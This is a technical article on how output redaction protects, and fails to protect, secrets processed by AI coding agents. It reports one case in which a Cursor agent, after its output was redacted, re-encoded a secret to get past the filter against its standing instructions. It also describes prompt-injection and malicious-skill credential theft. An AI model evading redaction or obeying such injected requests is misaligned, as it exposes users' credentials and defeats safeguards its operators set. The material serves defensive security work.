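# The limits of output redaction for secrets that AI agents process

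## How secrets reach an AI agent and where redaction steps in

Output redaction means searching a program's output for secrets and replacing each one with a marker such as "REDACTED". A secret is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a private key, a token, or an API key, which is the long string a program presents to an online service to identify itself. Programmers have long masked secrets in their logs this way. Redaction is harder with AI agents because they handle secrets in the middle of their work, and the software around them copies most of that work to several places.

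An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on their results. The model only takes in and produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the harness gives the model a list of the available tools, the model writes a request to use one (a tool call), and the harness runs the tool and puts the result in the next prompt. Most coding agents have a tool that runs terminal commands, so a tool result can contain any file the user has permission to open or anything a program prints.

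A model's context window is the text it receives at each step, including earlier messages and tool results. The earlier text must be sent again because the model keeps nothing between requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex adds each tool result to the end of the previous prompt and resends the whole prompt. One user instruction can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. When the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

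An agent that reads a password once sends it to the model provider again at every later step, whether or not the task still needs it.

### One deployment, seven copies

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing deployment. The agent reads a configuration file that holds a database password and the API key for a hosting service. It then runs the deployment command, which fails with an error message that contains the API key. Finally, the agent writes the developer a short summary of what went wrong.

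That takes three requests to the model. The first contains only the task. The second adds the file, which contains both secrets. The third adds the error message, so it includes the password once and the key twice. If the developer then types "thanks, try the staging server too", a fourth request sends all of it again.

Everyone in this example acted normally. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a similar case from an audit of agent session logs, in which the agent never opened a file of secrets. A debugging command listed the running processes, and the full command line of one included an Azure OpenAI key as a fallback value. The key entered the conversation with the rest of the listing and stayed there.

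By the time the developer reads the summary, up to seven kinds of copy exist. A redactor, the program that does the searching and replacing, can step in ahead of some of them:

1. **Process memory.** The harness and the deployment command both hold the key while they run. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a memory dump taken for debugging contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held, and Anthropic warns that the automatic clean-up does not delete it. No output exists yet, so there is nothing to redact.
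2. **Tool output.** The file's contents, and later the error message, come back to the harness as text.
3. **Model request.** The harness sends that text to the model provider. Anthropic's standard retention for commercial customers is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. *A redactor can sit before this copy: "before the model request".*
4. **Local transcript.** Claude Code writes whatever passes through a tool to an unencrypted file on the developer's machine and keeps it for 30 days by default. *A redactor can sit here: "before storage".*
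5. **Trace.** This is a stored record of the agent's run, with its prompts, tool calls, results and errors, which teams use for debugging. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a widely used standard for such records, has a field for the whole chat history given to the model, tool results included. Recording it is optional. A team that switches it on gets a fresh copy of the key with every request. *Before storage.*
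6. **Error report.** If the harness or the deployment tool reports its failures to an outside service, the error message can travel along with the key inside it. Claude Code connects to one such service, Sentry, by default when it runs on Anthropic's own API. *Before storage, and before the report leaves the machine.*
7. **Summary.** The model may quote the error message to the developer, who may paste it into a ticket. *A redactor can sit here: "before display".*

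### What each placement can still prevent

Masking a secret before the model request gives the most protection, because a model that never received the secret cannot quote it in a summary or pass it to another tool. The secret also stays out of the transcript and the trace, provided the harness writes them from the masked text rather than the raw tool output.

Xia and Park distinguish three places to put such a redactor: at the file system, so that sensitive file paths never appear in their original form; in the harness, where tool output enters the conversation, which they prefer; or at a gateway that all model requests pass through, as a last line of defence. Claude Code users can build the harness version themselves with hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Hooks*, hooks have been able to replace the output of any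 tool since May 2026. Hermes Agent includes a narrower version. According to Nous Research's *Security* page, it masks a handful of patterns, including GitHub tokens and anything after "password=", in error messages from plug-in tools before the model receives them. If the deployment command in the example were such a tool, that rule could catch the key in the error message, but it would not redact the configuration file, which the agent had read a step earlier.

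Even here, masking the deployment command's output cannot undo what the command has already done. It has loaded the key, presented it to the hosting service and perhaps written its own log. In Anthropic's table of what each hook can block, the entry for the hook that fires after a tool call includes the words "the tool already ran".

Redaction can also stop an agent from completing its task, since the model may need what the redactor removes. Xia and Park ran 200 synthetic tasks on each of four models. With the original text, the models completed between 93.5% and 100% of them. With generic labels in place of sensitive values, every model fell to 2.5%. The labels also replaced file paths, and an agent can hardly edit a file whose path it cannot see, so the drop shows how much harm crude masking can do but not the effect of hiding keys alone. Their system, SlotGuard, gives the model a fake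 key of the same format and puts the real one back when a tool needs it. With SlotGuard, the models completed between 89.5% and 100% of the tasks.

Timing also matters within this placement. Providers charge less for a prompt whose beginning they have recently processed, so, as Willison notes, coding agents avoid changing earlier parts of a conversation. Masking a key as soon as it arrives preserves this discount. If the redactor misses the key and masks it three steps later, it changes the beginning of the prompt and loses the discount, and the agent has already sent three requests containing the key.

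A redactor that acts before storage removes secrets from saved records but not from the request sent to the model. The agent OpenClaw works this way. Its *Gateway logging* page describes masking on the console, in log files, in exported log records and in session transcripts, before anything reaches the disk. For values of 18 characters or more, it leaves the first six and last four visible, presumably so that an engineer can identify the key. The monitoring company Grafana Labs offers both placements as separate products, a sanitizer that cleans traces before export and "guards" that clean requests before they reach the model. A team that installs only the sanitizer still sends the model provider every key in its requests.

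That can still be worth having, because stored copies last and more people can open them: colleagues with access to the trace viewer, whoever restores the backup, whoever gets the bug report. Anthropic applies the same idea when a Claude Code user agrees to share a session for product improvement. Claude Code masks known API key and token patterns before the upload and sends the rest of the conversation unchanged, including file contents. In the running example, this would probably mask the hosting key but might well miss the database password if it is just a word somebody chose.

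Masking text before display protects the person looking at the screen and anyone they forward the text to, and it keeps keys out of screenshots. But all the other copies exist by then, so a clean screen can mislead. One Hermes command lists past terminal commands for the user to review and masks the credentials in its output, but Nous Research states that the session database keeps each command as it ran. In Claude Code, a hook can alter the model's messages as they appear but cannot block them. If a hook tries to block a message, Claude Code shows the original text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a common mistake is to filter the replies that users see but not the output that goes to other agents.

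Telling the model not to reveal the key does not replace any of this. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* points out that a model cannot tag part of its context as sensitive, and that a cleverly worded message can get around an instruction never to reveal a token.

### How often programs print their secrets

The best evidence that the error message in the example is ordinary comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Skills are packages of written instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent a new ability, such as posting to a chat service. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP.

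The researchers began with static analysis, which examines skills without running them. A keyword search found descriptions and code that mentioned credentials. Further filters kept descriptions that mentioned sending or storing a credential or contained manipulative instructions, and code that passed a credential to a network call, a log statement or a file. The researchers then ran each of the 3,156 remaining skills in a sandbox, an isolated container with Claude Code and mock credentials. The credentials carried a unique marker so that any leak could be traced to its skill. Each skill ran three times on its advertised job and three times on material containing a hostile instruction, such as "output the API key". In these tests, 1,427 skills did something suspicious. Three of the researchers reviewed them by hand and cleared 907, mostly because many skills are meant to send a key to a declared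 service.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Chen and colleagues attributed 437 to negligence and 83 to malice. The negligent skills contained 1,371 separate issues. In 1,007 of these (73.5%), the code exposed credentials in its output, mostly through print and logging statements. The second most common issue, with 249 cases, was credentials written directly into the code or documentation.

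Leaks through debugging output result more from how agent frameworks work than from what programmers do. A debugging line that prints a key in an ordinary script shows it to whoever is at the terminal, but the same line in a skill sends the key to the model, because the framework captures everything the program prints and adds it to the context window. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access and refresh tokens this way.

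A redactor between program output and the context window would therefore have many secrets to remove. Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks put one there, and they list redacting this channel as an open problem. Their count is more likely too low than too high, because only skills that matched one of their keywords could reach the sandbox, and their code analysis did not follow a secret from one variable into another. Rates may differ in other marketplaces, but any framework that feeds printed output to the model will have the same weakness.

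### Accidents and attacks

Redaction works much better against the 437 negligent skills than against the 83 malicious ones, because a developer who forgot to remove a print statement is not trying to hide the key. The key appears whole, often next to a label like "access_token", on a channel the harness already captures.

A malicious skill can steal a secret without printing it. One that Chen and colleagues found offered weather forecasts but also read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an address the attacker controlled. The secret went from disk to network within the tool's own process, so it never appeared in the tool's output. Of the 520 skills, 68 sent credentials to attackers this way. Another malicious skill encoded its download command in Base64, which reversibly rewrites data as other characters, to get it past scanners. An attacker could disguise a key the same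 way.

Many leaks involve both a careless flaw and an attacker. Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 leaked consistently only when they met a hostile instruction. (Chen and colleagues also state that 466 of the 520 skills leak in "normal execution", which is hard to reconcile with this unless "normal" includes an ordinary job that involves a hostile web page.) A redactor would catch the key if the model repeated it unchanged, but the attacker chooses the wording of the request and can get around the redactor by asking for the key backwards.

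An attack also does not need a malicious tool. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the login details of fictional accounts and exposed them to phishing messages and web pages that impersonate a real service. All seven submitted account information to the fake pages, both when the user had asked them to log in and when the user had only asked them to sort an inbox. In these tests the information leaks through a form submission, so the agent's final message to the user need not contain any of it. Masking the password before the model request would not necessarily help either. An agent that logs in needs the real password at some point, and a system like SlotGuard supplies it when the tool runs. Unless that system also checks where the form is going, it will enter the real password into the fake page. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes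 a wrapper that also keeps the secret out of the context window, and calls it a "best-effort defense, not a security boundary".

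## Matching secrets the redactor already knows

A redactor finds a secret most easily when it already has a copy. In known-value matching, someone registers the exact values to protect, and the redactor searches all output for them and replaces every match with a marker. If the hosting key from the deployment example is on the list, the redactor will find it in the error message without any rule about what API keys look like. It would also find the database password, even if that is just a word somebody chose, which no format rule could recognise.

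### Searching for hundreds of values at once

The obvious method, searching the text once for each secret, becomes slow as the number of secrets grows. According to Gusfield's textbook, it takes O(n + zm) time, where n is the combined length of the secrets, z is their number and m is the length of the text. The zm term arises because each secret requires another full reading of the text.

Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, showed how to search a text for many keywords in one pass. Their method made a program that searched a library's citation index run five to ten times faster. In their example, the algorithm first merges the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers" into a single machine in which each state stands for the beginning of some keyword. Keywords that start alike share states, so "he", "his" and "hers" all pass through the same state for "h".

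Suppose the machine reads the word "ushers". No keyword starts with "u", so the machine stays in its start state. The letters "s", "h" and "e" take it to the end of "she", where it reports both "she" and the "he" inside it. The next letter is "r", and no keyword begins with "sher", so the machine drops to the state for "he", the longest shorter ending of "she" that also begins a keyword. It does this without rereading any text, then reads "r" and "s" and reports "hers".

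Each letter moves the machine forward by at most one state, and each drop undoes at least one earlier forward move. So there are fewer drops than letters, and a text of n letters takes fewer than 2n moves, however many keywords there are. More keywords only increase the machine's size and build time, in proportion to their combined length.

A workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub can use up to 300 stored secrets, according to GitHub's *Secrets reference*. Searching a log of one million characters separately for each of 300 secrets would mean reading about 300 million characters, while the merged machine would make fewer than two million moves.

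GitLab, another code-hosting company, published a draft of a masker that works differently, passing the text through a chain of filters, one per secret. The draft lists overloading the program that manages the jobs among its drawbacks. The masker looks for the longest secret first, as any redactor must. If the secrets are "mask" and "prefix_mask", replacing the shorter one first would leave "prefix_" in the log.

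### Who puts the values on the list

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests and deployments when developers change their code, has masked secrets in its logs for years. A developer stores a secret in GitHub's settings and refers to it in the file that describes the job. The runner, the program that carries out the job, then masks that value wherever it appears in the log. The developer doesn't have to register anything else. The runner also masks a few kinds of value that nobody has stored, such as Azure keys and database connection strings.

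GitHub's *Secrets* states that this redaction "is not guaranteed", because there are many ways to transform a value. The runner can redact only secrets that the current job uses. If one job leaves a key in a shared file and a second job prints the file, the second runner may never have received that key.

Users are responsible for registering any other values. GitHub (2019) added the `add-mask` command, which lets a job register them while it runs. GitHub's *Secure use reference* tells users to register any sensitive value that a job generates from a secret, and any encoded form of the secret.

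Users can easily forget to add a secret to the redactor's list. For example, GitHub limits a stored secret to 48 KB and suggests keeping anything larger in an encrypted file in the repository, with only the passphrase stored as a secret. The runner then has the passphrase on its list but not the contents of the file. If a later step prints the decrypted file, the log shows the secret in full. GitHub warns users about this.

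Secrets also have to be registered in time. According to *Masking sensitive data*, in the documentation of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, a mask has no effect unless it comes before any output. Registering a secret can also expose it. In GitLab's draft, a job registers a secret by printing a special line that contains it, and the masker removes that line from the log. In 2025, GitLab released an experimental feature for masking values during a job, but its developers still wanted a safeguard in case somebody misconfigured it, since the job would then print the secret while registering it.

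If a secret does reach the log, GitHub advises deleting the log and rotating the secret, which means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one.

A build job usually needs the same few secrets every time, so a careful developer can register them all. But an agent may open an unexpected file, and known-value matching cannot redact a key that nobody registered.

### Sim's registry

Users of Sim, an open-source platform for building agent workflows, don't have to register secrets themselves. Sim's runtime fetches each secret, calls the tools and sends the requests to the model, so it already has the value a log filter would need to look for.

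Each run in Sim keeps a registry of secrets, which starts with every credential available to the run. Sim activates a secret only when the run fetches a value that matches the stored one, so mentioning the name STRIPE_KEY in text isn't enough. Sim then searches for that value in any data about to leave the run and replaces it with the variable's name in double braces, as in {{STRIPE_KEY}}. With the name in place of a plain "REDACTED", an engineer reading the trace of a failed payment can see that the Stripe key was involved and replace the key if necessary.

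GitHub's runner masks secrets in logs, while Sim redacts them in more places. Sim treats the model as an outside party, so it replaces secrets before sending a request to the model provider. It also searches structured tool results, where a key can be nested several levels deep, as well as error messages and stack traces, because services often repeat part of a failed request in the error they return.

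A run's registry is not enough to protect stored data. Suppose an agent saves a report containing a key to a workspace file, and a different workflow later reads the file. The second run never fetched the key, so the key would be missing from its registry and handled as ordinary text. Sim therefore stores an encrypted provenance record alongside the file, showing which secrets went into its contents. A later run can use the record to tell data known to be clean from data with an unknown history.

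Sim handles data with an unknown history differently in two situations. When a run is about to send data out and the registry is incomplete, Sim withholds the content and keeps only harmless details such as the timing and the type of error. When a run reads old stored data that has no record, Sim lets it through and writes an entry in an audit log, because refusing would lock teams out of their own tables. That seems a reasonable compromise, but a key saved before the records existed can still reach a model. Sim's article gives no figures for how often the system misses a secret or withholds something harmless.

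### Why very short secrets go unmasked

A redactor that replaces every occurrence of a secret value also replaces text that matches it by chance. Among random digits, a given four-digit PIN appears about once in every 10,000 positions, and a given eight-digit number about once in every 100 million. Real logs produce more accidental matches because they repeat the same dates, counters and words. Spacelift's *Why is part of my logs being unexpectedly redacted or masked?* describes users of its infrastructure service who accidentally saved a single space as a secret, which caused the service to mask spaces throughout their output.

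Most systems therefore set a minimum length. Like GitHub Actions, CircleCI runs automated jobs. It doesn't mask values shorter than four characters, or the words "true" and "false". GitLab requires at least eight characters, according to the copy of its source file *maskable.rb* that the Linux distribution Debian republishes. Sim also requires eight. It rejected an entropy test, which measures how random the characters look, because a valid credential may be repetitive or purely numeric. Length is a better guide to how often a value will appear by accident.

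A minimum length doesn't always prevent a redactor from masking ordinary words. In *Why is "fortran" censored in the log display?*, on GitHub's forum, the developer mathomp4 found that word masked throughout a log. The cause was a Docker Hub username saved as a secret. Sim would leave "fortran" alone because seven letters is below its minimum, but if a database password were "production", Sim would replace that word everywhere.

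Such collisions do more harm with agents than in build logs. A human reader can usually work out what a missing word was, but an agent that receives source code with words replaced by redaction markers might write those markers into the file. Redaction can also expose a secret, as mathomp4 noticed, because someone who sees that an ordinary word is missing from a log can guess that the word is somebody's secret.

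Sim defends leaving short secrets unmasked by arguing that anyone who can see the surrounding text could usually work out such a small value. This is convincing for a setting with five possible values, but less so for a six-digit login code, because the service that checks the code will normally block someone after a few wrong guesses.

Microsoft's *Set secret variables* gives a similar reason for not masking fragments of secrets. Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's service for automated jobs, never masks a fragment on its own, so if the secret is "abc123", "abc" stays visible. Masking every fragment would make the logs unreadable.

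### Why a changed representation escapes

Known-value matching compares characters, but the same secret can take many forms that have few characters in common. Secrets often change form without anyone trying to hide them. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* warns that a shell, the program that runs terminal commands, may add escape characters when it prints a value containing quotation marks or dollar signs. The logged value then no longer matches the registered one. CloudBees also doesn't mask secrets inside Base64 output, which many ordinary tools produce.

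A secret can appear in three different Base64 forms, so registering only one with the redactor is not enough. Base64 encodes each group of three bytes as four characters. InQuest's *Base64 Encoded Regular Expressions for Fun and Profit* explains that the result for any byte depends on its position in its group. A secret inside a longer text can start at the first, second or third position, and each starting position produces different characters.

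YARA-X, a tool that security teams use to search files for known patterns, searches for all three Base64 forms of a word. For "ipsum" they are "aXBzdW", "lwc3Vt" and "pcHN1b". The Base64 encoding of any text that contains the word must include one of these. The tool leaves out the characters at either end because they also depend on the neighbouring text.

A common way of logging in to web services joins the username, a colon and the password, then encodes the whole string in Base64. With the username "admin", six characters come before the password, so the password starts at the first position in a three-byte group. With "deploy", seven characters come before it, so it starts at the second. A redactor that searches only for the Base64 form of the password alone would catch the first login at best.

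Leaving out the end characters means the search can also match slightly different text. VirusTotal's *Text patterns* notes that in older versions of YARA, a search for the Base64 form of "This program cannot" could also match "Dhis program cannow". Such false matches do little harm in a redactor, but it should also mask the characters next to the match, because they still contain a little of the secret.

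### How quickly the variants multiply

Encodings can also be nested, as when a program puts Base64 text into a web address and then encodes the address. If a redactor supports six encodings, a secret has 6 encoded forms after one layer, 36 after two and 216 after three, for a total of 258 besides the original.

| Layers of encoding | New forms per secret | Total per secret | Total for 300 secrets |
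|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 36 | 42 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 216 | 258 | 77,400 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1,554 | 466,200 |

These figures count Base64 as one encoding. If it is one of the six and each of its three alignments needs its own pattern, the six encodings count as eight, and three layers give 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 patterns per secret.

With Aho and Corasick's method, a longer list makes the machine take more memory and longer to build, but scanning still takes fewer than two moves per character, whether the list has 300 entries or 77,400. However, the list can't cover every possible encoding, so the redactor misses a secret that uses a seventh encoding or one more layer of encoding.

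### Values computed from a secret

All the variants so far are re-encodings, which anyone can reverse to recover the secret. A redactor can compute them in advance from the secret alone. Other values are derived from a secret but don't contain it in any form, so no list of encodings will include them.

A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of some data that can't be directly reversed. A redactor could add a key's hash to its list, but programs often hash a key together with other data, which produces a different hash. Leaking the hash of a long random key is mostly harmless, but an attacker can recover a weak password from its hash by hashing likely passwords until one matches.

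A digital signature depends on both the private key and the message, so a redactor can't compute it before the message exists. The same is true of a signed token such as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text that a server accepts as proof of identity because of its signature. A job might use a private key to create a new JWT every hour. Anyone who holds the JWT can use it to gain access, but searching it for the private key finds nothing. The runner doesn't mask a secret derived from another secret unless someone registers it, so GitHub has a code-scanning rule for this type of mistake.

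This isn't a rare case. GitLab drafted its masker because at least one customer kept finding secrets in job logs. GitLab already masked that customer's stored secrets, but the logs still exposed others, mostly temporary tokens that jobs had obtained from other services in exchange for stored credentials.

To fix this, the code that creates or receives such a token has to register it with the redactor before anything else can print it. Agent software can do this for tokens that its own login code obtains. It's much harder when the agent writes a script that logs in and gets a token, because the surrounding software doesn't receive the token until the script prints it.

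### Two cases from practice

Cursor's coding tool runs cloud agents on remote machines, with secrets that users supply. In 2026, a user reported in the company's forum that an agent had displayed one of these secrets (*Agent was able to print Runtime secret*). According to the agent, its first attempts to print the value came out as "REDACTED", and it then wrote the value to a file and displayed the file in a different representation, which the filter didn't block.

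A Cursor employee confirmed that the filter searches for the secret as a continuous string in the output of terminal commands and the file-reading tool, so it misses a value that a command has transformed. The employee called this a known limitation and said the company was reviewing its redaction more broadly, but gave no date for a fix.

No attacker was involved. The user wanted to see the value, and the agent treated the redaction as an obstacle to the task, even though its standing instructions told it not to reveal secrets. A build script that prints a masked value continues to its next line, but an agent may try another way to show the value, so transformed secrets will probably appear more often in agents' output than they did in build logs.

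The second case was an attack in March 2025, when someone took over tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub Actions that lists which files have changed. It affected over 23,000 repositories, according to GitHub's advisory (republished by CIRCL, 2025). The altered add-on encoded the jobs' secrets before writing them to the logs, so GitHub's runner didn't redact them even though they were on its list. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told investigators in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that the secrets might be encoded twice in Base64.

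GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, examined public logs and found 1,104 workflow runs in the attack period, 276 of which showed signs of the attack. It counted 603 exposed secrets, including 466 temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each job and that expire when the job ends or within a day. When GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets, it could confirm only 1% as still valid. Short lifetimes and quick replacement limited the harm, and masking contributed little.

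### Registering the common variants

The natural response is to add each secret's likely encodings to the list. GitHub did this in 2025 for secret scanning, a separate service that searches code repositories for known kinds of token. In February, GitHub announced that the service could detect the Base64 forms of four types of GitHub token. In October, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025), it added about 20 types from other companies, including Anthropic, AWS and GitLab. By default, it also blocks uploads of code that contains one of them.

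Log masking can use the same technique. According to an older GitHub guide, the runner looks for exact values and common encodings such as Base64. For agents, it would be sensible to match Base64 in all three alignments, URL encoding, and the escaped forms that shells and data formats produce. Ordinary software often creates these forms, so matching them would catch many accidental leaks with very little overhead. It would also catch an agent that encodes a key in one of these forms to get around a filter.

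They would do much less against someone who controls the code. A list that included double Base64 encoding might have caught the tj-actions output, but attackers who know about the list can choose an encoding that isn't on it, or send the secrets over the network instead of printing them to the log. The same GitHub guide calls log redaction "not a true security boundary" for this reason.

Sim's matcher looks only for a secret's exact value and does not cover every encoding. No program can decide in general whether a piece of code will reveal a secret, so Sim also records which secrets each run fetched, on whose behalf, and through which part of the system. If a run later looks suspicious, its operator knows which keys to replace, even if none appear in the log.

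## Recognising secrets of unknown format

If nobody has registered a secret, the redactor has to recognise it from the text alone. It usually starts by comparing each string with the formats that companies use for their keys. For secrets with no such format, it can measure how random the characters look or pass the text to a trained model.

### What a format rule checks

A format rule describes what one kind of secret looks like, usually as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. Such rules work because many companies label their keys. GitHub's tokens once contained only digits and the letters a to f, so they looked like many other computer-generated identifiers. GitHub then allowed more characters and began each token with a prefix that shows its type, such as `ghp_` for a personal access token (GitHub, *Authentication token format updates*, 2021).

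Apps that work on GitHub repositories use installation tokens, which begin with `ghs_`. Until early 2026, a redactor could recognise them with this rule:

`ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`

A match must begin with `ghs_`. The square brackets list the characters allowed after that, here letters and digits, and the braces specify how many there must be, so a full match is 40 characters long. The prefix is the main safeguard against accidental matches, because in random text made of letters, digits and underscores, `ghs_` would appear at about one position in 16 million.

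In April, GitHub (2026) announced that new installation tokens would have about 520 characters, made up of `ghs_`, the app's ID, an underscore and a JWT. GitHub warned that the old rule might not match them. The rule needs 36 letters or digits in a row, and the underscore after the app's ID comes too early for that. A redactor could therefore miss the new tokens even though they keep the same prefix. A separate rule for JWTs might still catch most of each token.

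GitHub (2026) now recommends `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which also allows dots, hyphens and underscores and sets no maximum length. GitHub, which issues the tokens, published its advice on 15 May and corrected the rule on 26 May.

Some formats also include a checksum, which is one or more characters calculated from the rest, such as the last digit of a payment card number. Only one of the ten possible digits is correct, so the check rejects nine out of ten random numbers. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between cooperating AI agents, treats card numbers that pass this check as reliable finds. It flags strings that match only the pattern but doesn't count them.

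The number of formats a redactor covers depends on who wrote its rules. According to GitHub, GitHub Actions masks 14 kinds of value in its logs without anyone registering them. Nine are keys for Microsoft's Azure cloud or GitHub's own tokens. The list doesn't include AWS keys or any AI company's keys, so an unregistered OpenAI key would probably stay visible unless it came after the word "Bearer" in a request header.

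LangWatch stores traces of coding agents. Its *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes three layers of redaction. The first applies rules for known vendors, including AWS, Anthropic and Stripe. The second masks any random-looking string that follows a vendor-style prefix, even if LangWatch has no rule for that vendor. The third uses context, so if the text reads "the admin password is", LangWatch masks the value that comes next.

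The surrounding words alone would be a poor guide to whether a value is secret. In Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills, 8,679 of the 17,022 skills contained a credential-related keyword, often in harmless sentences like "you will need an API key to use this skill". LangWatch's second and third layers therefore mask a value only if the value itself looks random enough. This keeps commit hashes and placeholders such as YOUR_API_KEY readable, and LangWatch considers masking too much as serious a bug as a leak. But a password that is an ordinary word may also stay readable, even directly after "the admin password is".

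### Keys that end in a hyphen

A rule can also miss keys in the format it describes. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) reports a test of GitHub Autopilot, a scanner that Mishra wrote. Mishra generated keys from the scanner's rules and placed them in the kinds of text where real keys appear, such as web addresses and function calls. In ten of the twelve settings, the right rule recognised at least 99.7% of the keys. When a key ended in a hyphen, the figure fell to 52%.

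The cause was the code `\b` at the end of five of the 24 rules. It stands for a word boundary, which is a point between a letter, digit or underscore and any other character. If a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, there is no boundary between them because neither is a letter, digit or underscore, so the match fails.

Keys for the email service SendGrid end in 43 characters from a set of 64 that includes the hyphen. One key in 64 therefore ends in a hyphen, and the rule misses all of these. A rule that sets only a minimum length usually still matches everything before the final hyphen, so a redactor using it would leave only that hyphen behind, which is harmless.

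Mishra's first repair fixed these cases but broke others, in which a hyphen came after the key. Only rerunning the tests revealed this.

Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, misses some keys because of the character that follows them. In the version Mishra tested, the rules for six of the nine key types it detected require the key to be followed by a character such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. Gitleaks misses these keys before a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Ampersands separate the parameters in a web address, so it misses a key that has another parameter after it. Error messages can expose such keys because they often include the full address of a failed request.

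Both projects' tests had missed these flaws because their examples put the key in quotation marks. A redactor that reuses such a rule will have the same flaw.

### Secrets that no rule describes

Passwords that people choose have no fixed format, and neither do many tokens that companies create for their own internal services. A redactor can recognise such a token by format only if somebody designed a format for it and added a matching pattern to the redactor. LangWatch lets customers add these patterns.

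Secret detectors need regular additions as new providers appear. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,270 providers that issue authentication keys. GitGuardian added 105 detectors for specific services in 2025. It also found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in public code, which it cites as an example of the delay before protection covers a new provider. These figures come from a company that sells secret detection. GitHub is also adding detectors, including 37 in March 2026, according to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*.

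Tokens issued during a run are harder still to recognise, because nobody can register them in advance. The GitLab customer whose job logs kept exposing temporary tokens had this problem. A format rule will catch a token with a known prefix, but many tokens have none. The test job in GitLab's draft creates a secret from 12 random bytes and prints it as 16 Base64 characters, with no prefix and no label beside it. An agent that writes its own login script could easily print the same kind of string.

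GitGuardian has the newest figures on how many leaked secrets fit no vendor's format. Of the secrets it found in public GitHub commits in 2025, 44.6% matched no detector for a specific service, down from 53.7% the year before. Part of the fall comes from new detectors for secrets that GitGuardian would once have counted as generic. The 44.6% includes private keys, which often begin with a standard header that a general rule can find. But it excludes secrets that GitGuardian failed to detect, most of which probably have no vendor format either.

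Other studies found more secrets without a format. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*, estimate that 60% of the secrets in their collection lack a distinctive structure. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) sorts 4,583 credentials by type and puts 30.44% under passwords and only 7.14% under predefined patterns. (Its percentages add up to more than 100, so some categories must overlap.)

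All three sources cover stored code. Agent traces may well contain a larger share of unrecognisable secrets, since they also record temporary tokens that never get into a repository.

### Measuring how random a string looks

Entropy tests score a string with Claude Shannon's formula:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For each distinct character, p is the fraction of the string it makes up. The sum runs over all distinct characters, and H is in bits per character.

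In the string "deadbeef", the letter "e" makes up three eighths of the characters, "d" two eighths, and "a", "b" and "f" one eighth each. The "e" contributes 0.53 bits, the "d" 0.50 and the other three 0.375 each, for a total of 2.16 bits. Repeating the string four times doesn't change these shares, so the 32-character version also scores 2.16.

H is highest when no character repeats. Each of the n characters then has a share of 1/n, and the formula gives log₂ n. The password "hunter2" has seven different characters and scores log₂ 7, or 2.81. No seven-character string can score higher, even one from a perfect random number generator.

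Entropy tests miss many short secrets because they use fixed thresholds. Spinov's *Your AI Agent Logged Its Own API Key* gives the defaults for detect-secrets, an open-source scanner from Yelp, as 4.5 bits for Base64 text and 3.0 for hexadecimal. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n bits, so reaching 4.5 takes at least 23 characters. The random token in GitLab's test job has 16 characters and can score at most 4.0. Many longer random strings also fall short because some characters repeat by chance. A random 30-character Base64 string scores about 4.5 on average, so the test misses roughly half of them.

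Hexadecimal text needs its own threshold because it uses only 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character at any length. But a threshold of 3.0 also catches Git commit hashes, which are harmless strings of 40 hexadecimal characters that usually score well above 3.0.

Spinov wrote a small redactor for agent logs that combines six format rules with an entropy test (threshold 3.6 bits) on strings of 20 characters or more. On ten made-up log lines, the redactor masked all six secrets with known formats, and the entropy test caught a seventh with an unknown format. It also masked "trustpilot-review-scraper-v2-prod", the name of one of Spinov's programs.

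| String | Characters | Bits per character | Actually a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deadbeef" four times | 32 | 2.16 | No |
| "hunter2" | 7 | 2.81 | Yes, as a password |
| "trustpilot-review-scraper-v2-prod" | 33 | 3.78 | No |
| GitLab's random test token | 16 | At most 4.00 | Yes |
| The alphabet, a to z | 26 | 4.70 | No |

No threshold separates the secrets in this table from the harmless strings. The alphabet scores highest because the formula counts characters and ignores their order. When Mishra ran GitHub Autopilot on real code, its entropy test likewise flagged a constant that listed the characters allowed in web addresses.

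A better test measures how unusual a string is. *Rare Not Random* does this with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a language model. Common words become one long piece, while unfamiliar text breaks into many short ones, so a low number of characters per piece suggests a secret. The six-character password "mcjrx4" breaks into four pieces and scores 1.5, well below the cutoff of 2.5, although its entropy is only 2.58 bits.

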